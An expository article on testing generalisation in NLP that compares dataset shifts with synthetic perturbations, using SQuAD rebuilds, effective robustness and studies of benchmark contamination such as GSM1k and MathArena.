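# Dataset Shift and Synthetic Perturbation as Tests of Generalisation in NLP

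## The two kinds of test and the claim that one is more realistic

In natural language processing (NLP), generalisation is a model's ability to apply what it learned from its training data to new data. For decades researchers measured it only by splitting a single collection of text at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the other. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that models tested this way had reached human-level scores on a wide range of tasks by 2019, but that other studies found such models failing when the test data differed from the training data in topic, genre or how it was collected.

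A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and its test data. Researchers commonly create one in two ways. They can collect a second test set for the same task, from another source or with different people writing the questions, and leave the items unedited. This is a dataset shift, in a narrow sense of the term. Or they can edit existing test items, for example by adding typos or a distracting sentence, paraphrasing a question, or changing a number in it. This is a synthetic perturbation. Much of the work on robustness (how well a model's performance holds up under a shift) uses one of these methods, and some researchers consider dataset shift the more realistic test.

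### One question under both tests

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each question comes with one paragraph, and the answer is always a stretch of words in it. For example, a paragraph from the article on Super Bowl 50 says that Peyton Manning, at 39, became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and that the previous record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is "John Elway".

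A model that answers "Elway" earns partial credit under F1. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, here 1. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced, here ½. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 1 × ½ ÷ (1 + ½) = ⅔, or about 67 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. If several people supplied reference answers, the best match counts. A model's score on a test set is its average F1 over all the questions.

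Language models can be applied to SQuAD in different ways. In fine-tuning, developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on SQuAD's training questions, which changes its weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts one or more solved examples in the prompt before the question. A zero-shot model gets the passage and the question with no examples.

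A dataset shift test gives such a model the same task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, but with a different kind of text. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* by repeating SQuAD's procedure on new sources, including Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, read each passage and wrote questions about it. In an invented example, a reviewer says that she bought a kettle to replace one that leaked, that the lid sticks, and that it boils a litre in three minutes. The question is how long the kettle takes to boil a litre, and the answer is "three minutes".

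Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, modified existing examples instead. They kept the Super Bowl paragraph and its question but added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A program generates such sentences by replacing the names and numbers in the question with similar ones, adding a fake answer and turning the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar. The added sentence is not about Super Bowl XXXIII, so the correct answer is still John Elway. A version of BiDAF, a neural question-answering model from 2016, answered "John Elway" on the original paragraph and "Jeff Dean" on the modified one.

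Because Jia and Liang only added one sentence to the end of a paragraph, that sentence must have caused any change in a model's answer. A mistake on a question about a kettle review is harder to explain. It could come from the vocabulary, the loose grammar of reviews, the kinds of questions people ask about kettles, or simply a harder question. But the review is more realistic, because shoppers do write that way and a Wikipedia editor would not end a paragraph on Peyton Manning with a sentence about Champ Bowl XXXIV.

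### From photographs to question answering

Researchers on question answering now use a distinction between natural and synthetic shifts that comes from work on images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They called a shift synthetic if someone had modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Examples include noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, stylised copies of photographs, and the usual kind of adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. They called a shift natural if the test set held only unmodified images.

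Their natural shifts fall into three groups:

- Consistency shifts use neighbouring frames of a video, which look alike to a person, and score a model on whichever frame in the neighbourhood it does worst on.
- Dataset shifts use photographs that other people collected in another way for a compatible set of categories. ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set, is an example.
- Adversarially filtered shifts use unmodified photographs that someone selected because a model failed on them. The makers of ImageNet-A downloaded a large number of labelled images from Flickr and other sites and kept those that one standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified.

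Taori and colleagues accepted that synthetic tests are useful, since anyone can define a blur exactly and apply it to any picture, and adversarial examples matter for security. But a model in use has to cope with changes of lighting, scene and object type that have no exact definition, because nobody made them on purpose. They worried that people would mistake success on synthetic changes for success on natural ones, and in their results there was often little or no transfer between the two.

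Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to text in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, which compares over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Their example of dataset shift is a pair of test sets, one built from Wikipedia articles and the other from Amazon reviews, perhaps with a different crowdsourcing process. They write that such shifts leave existing test items unedited and are "therefore more representative of generalization challenges arising 'in the wild'".

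The "therefore" moves from how the test items were produced to how well they represent what a system will get in use. That step needs a further premise, that unedited test sets tend to resemble real use more closely than edited ones do. But unedited test sets vary in this respect. The kettle review could be real, but a crowdworker, not a shopper, wrote the question, for pay and with the answer in view. The 15 datasets of Awadalla and colleagues include questions that people typed into Google, which are about as close to ordinary use as a test set gets, but also questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and samples generated from a knowledge base. Meanwhile, an edited test that adds typos imitates something real users do. These examples don't refute the claim, which is about a tendency, but they show that the definitions alone don't establish it.

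Statisticians use "dataset shift" for any change between training and test in the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs x and right answers y. In that broad sense, the Jeff Dean sentence also produces a dataset shift. Hupkes and colleagues use the same condition to define shifts in general, then factor the distribution as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). If only p(x) changes, the inputs look different but the right answer to any given input stays the same, which is called a covariate shift. If p(y | x) changes, the same input has a different right answer. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. The kettle question and the Jeff Dean paragraph are both meant as covariate shifts. From here on, "dataset shift" has the narrow sense used by Taori and colleagues and Awadalla and colleagues.

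### Natural or artificial, new or edited

The contrast between a dataset shift and a synthetic perturbation conflates two questions. The first is whether the change came about for people's own reasons or a researcher made it to test a model. The second is whether the test item is new or an altered version of an old one. Either answer to the first question can go with either answer to the second.

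| | Natural change | Artificial change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New item | A question about an Amazon review | A sentence pair that a researcher's template produced |
| Old item, altered | A SQuAD question put to the paragraph as Wikipedia's editors later reworded it | The Super Bowl paragraph with the Jeff Dean sentence |

The claim about realism is a comparison between the top left and bottom right cells of this table. These cells differ in both artificiality and change of item, so if models do worse on one than on the other, we cannot tell which difference is responsible without looking at the other two cells.

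For the bottom left, suppose an editor tidies the Super Bowl article and moves Elway's record into its own sentence. The old question can still be asked about the new passage, which is nearly the same as the original, but no researcher made the change. The closest equivalent in images is the video frames in the consistency shifts, which are nearly identical and differ because of ordinary movement.

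HANS, a test set from 2019, belongs in the top right. It tests natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on the usual datasets for this task tend to answer yes when the two sentences share most of their words, so HANS uses templates to generate pairs where this habit gives the wrong answer. To give an invented example, "The senator thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the senator" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. Such sentences are new and grammatical, but no one wrote them to communicate something.

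HANS is a challenge set, built to probe a particular weakness and not to represent ordinary text. The term describes a purpose, so challenge sets appear in more than one cell. Jia and Liang made their test items by adding a sentence to existing ones, and they too were probing a single weakness. They call it overstability, a model's inability to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

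Contrast sets sit in the bottom right with the Jeff Dean paragraph, but they change existing test items slightly so that the right answer changes too. For example, one could edit the Super Bowl question to ask about the quarterback who was 39 in Super Bowl 50, and the answer would become Peyton Manning. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives the general rule. A robust model should keep its answer when an edit preserves the label (the right answer), and change its answer to match when the edit changes the label. An edit can preserve the label without preserving the meaning, as the Jeff Dean sentence does by adding to what the paragraph says without changing the answer.

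Wang and colleagues cite a check of several existing perturbation methods in which a significant portion of the edits meant to preserve the label either changed it or left human raters in disagreement. On such items, a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Newly written questions can also have faulty reference answers, but an automatic edit can introduce this error into an item that was sound.

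Neither of the two questions covers how the test items were selected, which matters for ImageNet-A. Its photographs are new and unaltered, so Taori and colleagues count the shift as natural. But the photographs were selected because one network got them wrong, so they are a poor sample of the pictures people take. Even when every item in a test set is unedited, whether the set is representative depends on how the items were chosen.

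### Perturbation as one more distribution shift

Some researchers treat the two tests as the same in kind. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, count test data as out-of-distribution if it comes from any distribution other than the training distribution P₀. On this view, editing a text from P₀ simulates a draw from a nearby distribution, so a perturbation is a subtle domain shift. The comparison has some merit, since new domains and misspellings both introduce words that the model has seldom or never seen. Wang and colleagues had proposed much the same unification two years earlier. They define a model's robustness as its expected accuracy on a test distribution D′ that differs from the training distribution D, and researchers can construct D′ by perturbation or find it in naturally occurring data.

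The unification fits less well when the attacker chooses the edit to suit the model, as often happens. In Jia and Liang's main procedure, crowdworkers approve up to five distracting sentences for an item, a program tries each one on the model, and the model's worst answer counts. Two models may then face different sentences on the same item, so there is no single D′ on which both have a score. (Jia and Liang also ran a variant that adds one approved sentence at random, without querying the model.) Li and colleagues accordingly find two ways of scoring. For text from a new domain, and for data that breaks a known shortcut (a feature that goes with the right answer in training but is not the reason for it), researchers report accuracy or F1, as they would on ordinary test data. For adversarial attacks, they report the share of items on which the attack succeeds and the number of times it had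 to query the model. To unify the scoring, Li and colleagues suggest building the adversarial examples against one model and then scoring other models on them. The same difficulty can arise without edits. The consistency shifts of Taori and colleagues also use the worst frame for each model, and those frames are natural.

Even if one fully accepts the unified definition, it does not refute the claim about realism, because knowing that both tests use some D′ other than D does not tell us which D′ is closer to the text a system gets in use. Li and colleagues come close to agreeing with Awadalla and colleagues on this. They warn that adversarial robustness may be a poor proxy for realistic scenarios, since perturbation can produce text that hardly ever occurs. Rare failures can still be worth looking for with a test unlike ordinary use, and Li and colleagues make exceptions for systems whose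 errors could be disastrous, systems used everywhere and in unforeseeable ways, and systems with determined attackers, such as fake news filters. As an example of the second kind, they recall that Facebook's translation system once rendered the Arabic for "good morning" as "attack it", and that police arrested the man who had posted it.

The GenBench taxonomy by Hupkes and colleagues divides the tests more finely, sorting generalisation experiments along five axes. A later version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers over 700 experiments. One axis is the source of the shift, which has four values depending on what the experimenter controls. To define these values, Hupkes and colleagues imagine a base distribution of all the data in an experiment, a property τ of each item, such as its length or date, and a rule that uses τ to assign items to training or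 test.

- In a naturally occurring shift the experimenter controls neither the data nor the rule, and simply uses two existing corpora.
- With a partitioned natural corpus the data are natural but the experimenter sets the rule, for instance by putting the longer sentences in the test set.
- In a generated shift one side is natural, and the experimenter constructs the other side, usually the test data, to have particular properties.
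- In a fully generated experiment both sides are artificial.

The kettle question falls under the first value and the Jeff Dean paragraph under the third. The second is the most interesting for the present distinction, because the experimenter creates the shift without editing or writing any sentences. The axis is less help in separating new items from edited ones, since HANS and the Jeff Dean paragraph are both generated shifts. It is useful because, as Hupkes and colleagues say, the source of a shift determines how much control the experimenter has and therefore what conclusions the experiment can support. An experimenter who writes the test data can tell what the model failed at. Using two existing corpora shows how a model handles text that people produced for other purposes, but the experimenter may not be able to tell why it failed.

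### Effective robustness

Either kind of test gives a model two scores, one on data like its training data (in-distribution) and one on the shifted data (out-of-distribution). The shifted score alone can be a misleading measure of robustness, as an example from Taori and colleagues shows. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point ahead on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points to the shift and A lost 5. B's lead may come entirely from being the better model on ordinary data.

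Their remedy is to ask how a model does under the shift compared with what its standard score would lead one to expect. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of a model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted test. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that is typical of ordinary models whose standard accuracy is x. The effective robustness of f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

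Taori and colleagues obtained β by fitting a line to the two accuracies of 78 standard models, which were trained without any special measure for robustness. They used a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the region near 100%, where each additional point is harder to gain. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

The example gives no β, so for illustration I assume that ordinary models with 80% on the standard test get 70% under the shift, and that those with 90% get 81%. Then ρ(A) = 75 − 70 = +5 points and ρ(B) = 76 − 81 = −5 points. A is the more robust model, and B, despite its higher shifted score, does worse than its standard accuracy would predict. The size of the drop does not determine effective robustness either. If ordinary models at 80% typically reached 75% under the shift, A would have an effective robustness of zero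 despite its small drop.

A high ρ can be worthless in practice, because a training method might raise it by lowering the standard score a lot and the shifted score a little. For this reason Taori and colleagues add a second quantity, relative robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy with the method minus its shifted accuracy without it. If A were the result of applying such a method to B, the relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point, and B would be the better choice for performance under the shift. A useful method must have both ρ and relative robustness above zero.

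The formula applies to synthetic shifts such as typos as well as natural ones such as Amazon reviews, because it needs only two test sets and a group of ordinary models that follow a clear trend. The result depends on which models count as ordinary. Awadalla and colleagues used the F1 score on SQuAD as acc₁ and the average F1 on their 15 other datasets as acc₂, and fitted the trend to fully fine-tuned models. Those models therefore have an effective robustness of about zero as a group, by construction, and zero-shot models and models using in-context learning came out as more robust in comparison. For a zero-shot model, however, SQuAD is not training data but one unfamiliar dataset among sixteen, so one would expect a smaller gap between it and the rest even if the model were no better at handling shift.

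## New test sets built to the old recipe from new text

Two existing question-answering datasets usually differ in several ways at once, including who wrote the questions, what instructions they followed and which texts they asked about. Human F1 scores on SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset about news articles, differ by 10 points, so a model's 10-point drop between the two may only mean that one test is harder. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by building four new versions of SQuAD's test set and changing only the source of the passages.

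### Four sources, one procedure

One of the four sets uses Wikipedia. Miller and colleagues drew 48 articles at random from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers had used, skipped any that were in SQuAD, and took the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The other sets use New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. In each case they sampled passages to match the lengths of those in SQuAD.

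They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the original interface, instructions, worker qualifications, time allowance and pay (adjusted for inflation). One worker wrote and answered up to five questions about each paragraph, and at least two others answered the same questions. The process differed from the original in two ways. They could not use the platform through which SQuAD's makers had reached workers, because it no longer existed, and they gave each worker at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

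SQuAD's leaderboard required teams to upload their models, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 submissions, unchanged, on the new questions. These included BiDAF models and fine-tuned versions of BERT and XLNet, language models from 2018 and 2019. For a human baseline, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's public development set. They first practised on 500 training questions, because F1 penalises a good answer that is longer or shorter than the reference.

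| New test set | Questions | Average model drop (F1) | Human drop (F1) | Slope | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The drops are relative to scores on the original SQuAD. The slope is from a straight line fitted to the models' scores on the new set against their SQuAD scores, and R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for. On Amazon reviews, models score on average 1.36 points higher for each extra point on SQuAD, so weak models lose the most. One BiDAF model fell from 77.2 to 56.2, and a BERT model from 92.7 to 80.8. The slope is above 1 partly because of the scale. On a probit scale, similar to the logit scale, the Amazon slope is 0.95 and R² rises to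 0.94.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. The BiDAF model, 93rd on SQuAD, was 95th on Amazon. The main exception was XLNet, the top model, which lost 13.4 points on Amazon while a variant of it lost 9.2. XLNet also lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times, where BERT lost about 2, and Miller and colleagues ruled out odd punctuation characters as the reason. So a SQuAD score was a good guide to which model would do best on Reddit or Amazon, and a poor guide to how well it would do. (The line fits less well when the same models face Jia and Liang's added sentences.)

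### Three parts of a gap

Miller and colleagues split the difference between the old and new scores into three parts. Let F(S) be a model's F1 on the original test set S, and F(S′) its F1 on the new one. Let F(D) and F(D′) be the scores it would get on unlimited supplies of questions from the same two sources. Then

F(S) − F(S′) = [F(S) − F(D)] + [F(D) − F(D′)] + [F(D′) − F(S′)].

(They write this in terms of losses, which reverses the signs.) The terms on the right cancel in pairs, so the equation always holds.

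- F(S) − F(D) is the adaptivity gap. Researchers see the scores on S, keep the changes that raise them and drop the rest, so after some years a model may suit those particular questions better than it suits others like them. This is adaptive overfitting.
- F(D) − F(D′) is the distribution gap, the effect of changing the source.
- F(D′) − F(S′) is the generalisation gap, the luck of which questions happened to land in the new sample. It is small with thousands of questions. The 95% confidence intervals on the new Wikipedia set average ±0.6 points.

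For the new Wikipedia set, D′ is nearly the same as D, so most of any gap should be adaptive overfitting. Miller and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between models' scores on the old and new sets, and 95% of the models scored within 2.7 points of their old score when tested on the new set. If teams had been fitting their models to the test questions during almost four years of intense competition on SQuAD, the best scores on the old set would have kept rising while scores on the new one levelled off.

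The slope of 0.92 leaves a little room for doubt because better models lost slightly more. XLNet lost 2.7 points and the BiDAF model 0.7. But the human baseline also lost 2.7 points, and the people who answered the questions had not spent years competing on SQuAD's test set. More likely, the new reference answers are a bit noisier, which lowers nearly perfect scores the most. When Miller and colleagues removed faulty questions and answers by hand, scores on this set rose by 0.86 points on average.

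The adaptivity gap does not depend on D′, so it is the same for all four new sets and cancels when they are compared with each other. BERT's score fell 10 points, from 90.8 on new Wikipedia articles to 80.8 on Amazon product reviews, while the human baseline fell 0.3 points, from 92.4 to 92.1. The small human drop also rules out the explanation that the review questions were unanswerable.

### Why the drops are hard to explain

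Miller and colleagues tested whether the scores dropped because the new sets contained more questions of the kinds on which models already scored lower. They reweighted a model's SQuAD score on each answer type by that type's share of the new set. Suppose half of SQuAD's answers are noun phrases, on which a model scores 100, and half are places, on which it scores 75. Its overall score is 87.5. If a new set has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the expected score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 75 = 82.5, so the change in the mix would explain a drop of 5 points.

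With the real answer types, this method predicted a drop of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, where the models lost 14.0. Grouping the questions by how much their syntax differed from that of the sentence containing the answer predicted a drop of 1.9 points. Grouping them by the reasoning they needed predicted almost no drop, although the mix of reasoning types had changed. In hand-labelled samples of 192 questions, 20.3% of the Reddit questions and 18.8% of the Amazon ones needed world knowledge to match the question's wording to the passage's, against 8.3% in SQuAD. Grouping the questions by passage length did not predict the drop any better.

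If w′ is a category's share of the new set, and s and s′ are the model's scores on that category in the old and new sets, the part of the drop not explained by the change in category mix is the sum of w′ × (s − s′) over all categories. On Reddit, with answer types as the categories, this comes to 11 or 12 points, so models did worse on Reddit questions than on SQuAD questions with the same type of answer. Bad questions don't explain the drop on Amazon either. Miller and colleagues inspected 1,839 doubtful Amazon questions by hand, removed 46 and discarded reference answers for another 282, and the average score fell by 0.09 points.

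The experiment therefore shows that the source of the text caused the drops, but it does not identify which difference between reviews and encyclopaedia articles was responsible, so a developer would not know what to change to repair the model. Miller and colleagues tested whether training on more varied data helps, using models from a 2019 competition that had been trained on five other question-answering datasets besides SQuAD. The best, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, but many of the others were no more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone, and all of them scored well below people.

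### GSM1k and the memory of old tests

SQuAD's official test set was secret, but its development set was public, and three leaderboard models had trained on it directly. They were easy to spot because their development scores were well above their test scores. This problem is much more common for large language models. They learn from text scraped from the internet, which can include the questions and answers of public tests, and a model that has seen a test item may recall the answer instead of working it out. This overlap between training and test data, called contamination, inflates F(S) and so adds to the adaptivity gap.

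Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the rebuilding method to GSM8k, a widely used set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems released by OpenAI in 2021. Their new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that paid annotators wrote without using language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems of a given difficulty, estimated from the number of calculation steps, and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person solved the problem without seeing the answer, and 1,375 of those passed a general audit. Zhang and colleagues then discarded more problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8k's, because large numbers are harder for models.

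They made three checks that the two sets were equally hard:

- Annotators who saw four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked the odd one out 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- Other annotators solved on average 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, older models that they took to be free of GSM8k, scored about the same on both. These are weak evidence, since GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

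Zhang and colleagues ran the models with a standard prompt containing five solved GSM8k training problems, and again with a prompt whose examples came from elsewhere. The table gives selected results, in percent correct and percentage points.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
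| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

A single model's drop can change by several points with the prompt, so the pattern across model families is better evidence. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test. Their evidence is that Mistral Large is the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of its largest model alone. Overfitted models can also solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost about 6 points but still got half of GSM1k right.

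To test whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues computed the per-character probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k's test problems, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, with a modest rank correlation of 0.36. Math-Shepherd was an exception, with one of the largest drops and a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues guess that its training, which rewarded correct reasoning steps, may have leaked information about GSM8k's solutions without showing the model the problems. The Llemma models were also exceptions, with high probabilities and almost no drop. Their developers published the training data and had found a few GSM8k problems in it. Developers can also overfit by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark, or by releasing whichever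 version of a model scores best on it.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of how benchmarks are designed, similarly argues that when a whole field works to improve on one benchmark, the surviving methods come to suit that benchmark, even if every developer acts in good faith. Miller and colleagues found little sign of this on SQuAD after almost four years, which suggests that selection alone does less damage than training on the items. But Zhang and colleagues' exceptions are a reason not to treat selection and training on the items as the only possibilities.

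A score on GSM1k measures generalisation to new problems of the same kind, and the drop from GSM8k measures how far the old score overstated it. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: exact copies of test items in the training data, restatements with the same meaning, and data from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of the same benchmark. A new set like GSM1k can expose copies and restatements, but not heavy training on thousands of similar school problems, which would raise the scores on both sets. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) treats this as a separate source of inflated scores and calls it biased overtraining. Detecting it requires a different kind of test material, such as the Reddit and Amazon text that Miller and colleagues used. But if a large language model does worse on the new source, one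 also needs new items from the old source to know how much of the drop comes from having memorised the old items.

### Refreshed tests in 2025 and 2026

Once a new test set is published, it can end up in training data, so Zhang and colleagues held GSM1k back and committed to releasing it by June 2025. Another approach is to use exams that are rewritten every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school competitions, the AIME and the HMMT. Because one year's exam can be harder than another's, it adjusted for difficulty using human contestants' scores. If the top 10% of people scored 60% one year and 50% the next, for example, a model's score should fall by about as much. Many models scored 10 to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40% higher. The discrepancy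 was much smaller for the HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

Even new exams can contain problems similar to older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found similar versions of 8 of the AIME's 30 online, though these were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results.

*VeRA* (2026) reached the same conclusion about AIME 2024 using machine-made variants of existing problems instead of a new exam. Across 16 models, the average score on most benchmarks hardly changed, but on AIME 2024 it fell by 14.21 points, and every model did worse. Scores on a control benchmark put through the same procedure fell by only about a point, so the variants were not much harder. The result shows that perturbing existing items can also detect contamination.

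Direct evidence of leaked test sets came in November 2026 from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. The researchers gave four publicly available base models (models with only general pre-training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched. By this rule, 80.1% of GSM8k's test problems had leaked into Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and 0.8% into DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test like SQuAD, between 1.9% and 3.3% of items had leaked into each of the four models.

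The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.17 to 68.55 and from first place among the four to last, while DeepSeek lost 1.5 points. On GSM8k alone, ERNIE went from 91.21 to 17.21. The corrected score is a lower bound on ability, because the model might have solved some of the leaked problems without the leak. Testing it on a set like GSM1k would show how many.

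The MathArena researchers have since turned to research mathematics and automated the writing of new questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes ArXivMath, a test with a new edition almost every month. A language model screens the abstracts of recent papers, writes a question with a single final answer from each suitable paper, and checks the question against the paper. A person then reviews it. Each edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work, and the researchers retire it after three months. The models being tested can run code but have no internet access, because they could otherwise look up the paper.

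Current models do well on ArXivMath. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5%, 91.5% and 90.4% on the August, September and October 2026 editions, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.0%, 82.1% and 79.8%. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are "almost always very consistent", which suggests that renewing the questions works. But single comparisons are noisy. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, fell from 64.2% in September to 45.7% in October, a drop of only about two standard errors because each edition has about 50 questions. ArXivMath also lacks a human measure of difficulty like the one for the AIME.

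Flawed items can also distort these comparisons. In February 2026 OpenAI examined why scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected working solutions. OpenAI urged researchers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, whose makers also took tasks from the change histories of software projects but made them longer and more realistic. SWE-Bench Pro may be a better test for that reason, but comparing a model's scores on the two would mix the effects of contamination, faulty checks and harder tasks.

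### How realistic a rebuilt test is

The clean comparison in Miller and colleagues' experiment depends on holding most conditions fixed, and those conditions are not realistic. The questions come from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada who had completed at least 1,000 tasks and had about four minutes per paragraph to write questions. Miller and colleagues also joined short newspaper paragraphs together, put each Reddit post's title in front of its body, stripped out the formatting and replaced every link with a placeholder word. These changes are harmless and were not meant to make a model fail, but they make Reddit posts look more like SQuAD passages.

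GSM1k follows its original, GSM8k, even more closely. Its annotators had instructions to write questions that were entirely original but "almost the same as what is found in the dataset". This suits a test for memorisation, where any other difference between the sets could confound the result, but it means that GSM1k provides little evidence of how a model would handle maths problems that people pose in their own words.

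For question answering, the most important feature of the recipe is that every question can be answered from its passage. But shoppers ask questions such as whether a kettle will fit under a low shelf when no review mentions its height. A test set built by SQuAD's original procedure contains no such questions, whether its passages come from Wikipedia or Amazon, so it cannot measure how often a model makes up an answer when the passage doesn't contain one.

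## Many models compared on many existing datasets

Miller and colleagues needed more than 37,000 new questions to change one condition at a time. Many public question-answering datasets already exist, and running a SQuAD model on another one takes only computing time. Researchers have therefore also compared hundreds of models on existing datasets. These comparisons are harder to interpret, but they can show which patterns hold across many models and kinds of text.

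### SQuAD against fifteen other datasets

Awadalla and colleagues treated SQuAD as the home dataset and tested over 350 models on it and on 15 others. Four of these were Miller and colleagues' new test sets. The other eleven came from MRQA, a 2019 competition, and their passages include CNN articles, English exams from China, medical articles, film plots and school science textbooks. The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They included encoder-only models such as BERT, which read text but do not write it; decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which write text piece by piece; and encoder-decoder models such as T5, which do both.

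Almost every model did worse on the other datasets, on average, than on SQuAD. Among models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, the SQuAD score predicted the average score elsewhere well, and the points lay close to a straight line on the logit scale. The three architectures all fell on the same line. Size made little difference either, at least among the BERT and GPT-2 models used to test it: larger models were not consistently further above or below the line. (The architecture comparison is imperfect, because the model families had learned from different pre-training text.)

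The comparison included two training methods designed to make models more robust, RXF and FreeLB. Both alter the numerical representation of the input during training. FreeLB searches for small changes that increase the model's error and trains on those, while RXF, in the variant Awadalla and colleagues ran, adds random noise and penalises the model if its output changes. Models trained with either method were no more robust to the new datasets than ordinary ones. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that earlier results may have been more positive because they did not cover question answering.

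How a model learned the task did matter. Zero-shot models and in-context models, which saw one or four solved SQuAD examples in the prompt, scored higher on the other datasets than fully fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score, but they were not the best models on those datasets. The top model on SQuAD was fully fine-tuned. It scored more than 10 points higher there than the best in-context model, and the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

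The robustness of models after few-shot fine-tuning, which uses only a handful of training examples, depended on the method. Models given a small new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage stayed near the ordinary trend. Models trained to write the answer as a continuation of the text, with no new layer, kept some of the robustness of zero-shot models. For GPT models fine-tuned in this second way, effective robustness fell as the number of SQuAD examples rose from 16 to 1,024, which Awadalla and colleagues interpret as over-specialisation to SQuAD. But effective robustness can fall even while scores on the other datasets rise, if they rise more slowly than the SQuAD score would predict.

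The averages hide three exceptions:

- On the new Wikipedia test set, all models scored about the same as on SQuAD.
- On DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic or counting, fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and quickly after that.
- On SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with Google search results, a better SQuAD score helped less than elsewhere, and most zero-shot and in-context models had no extra robustness.

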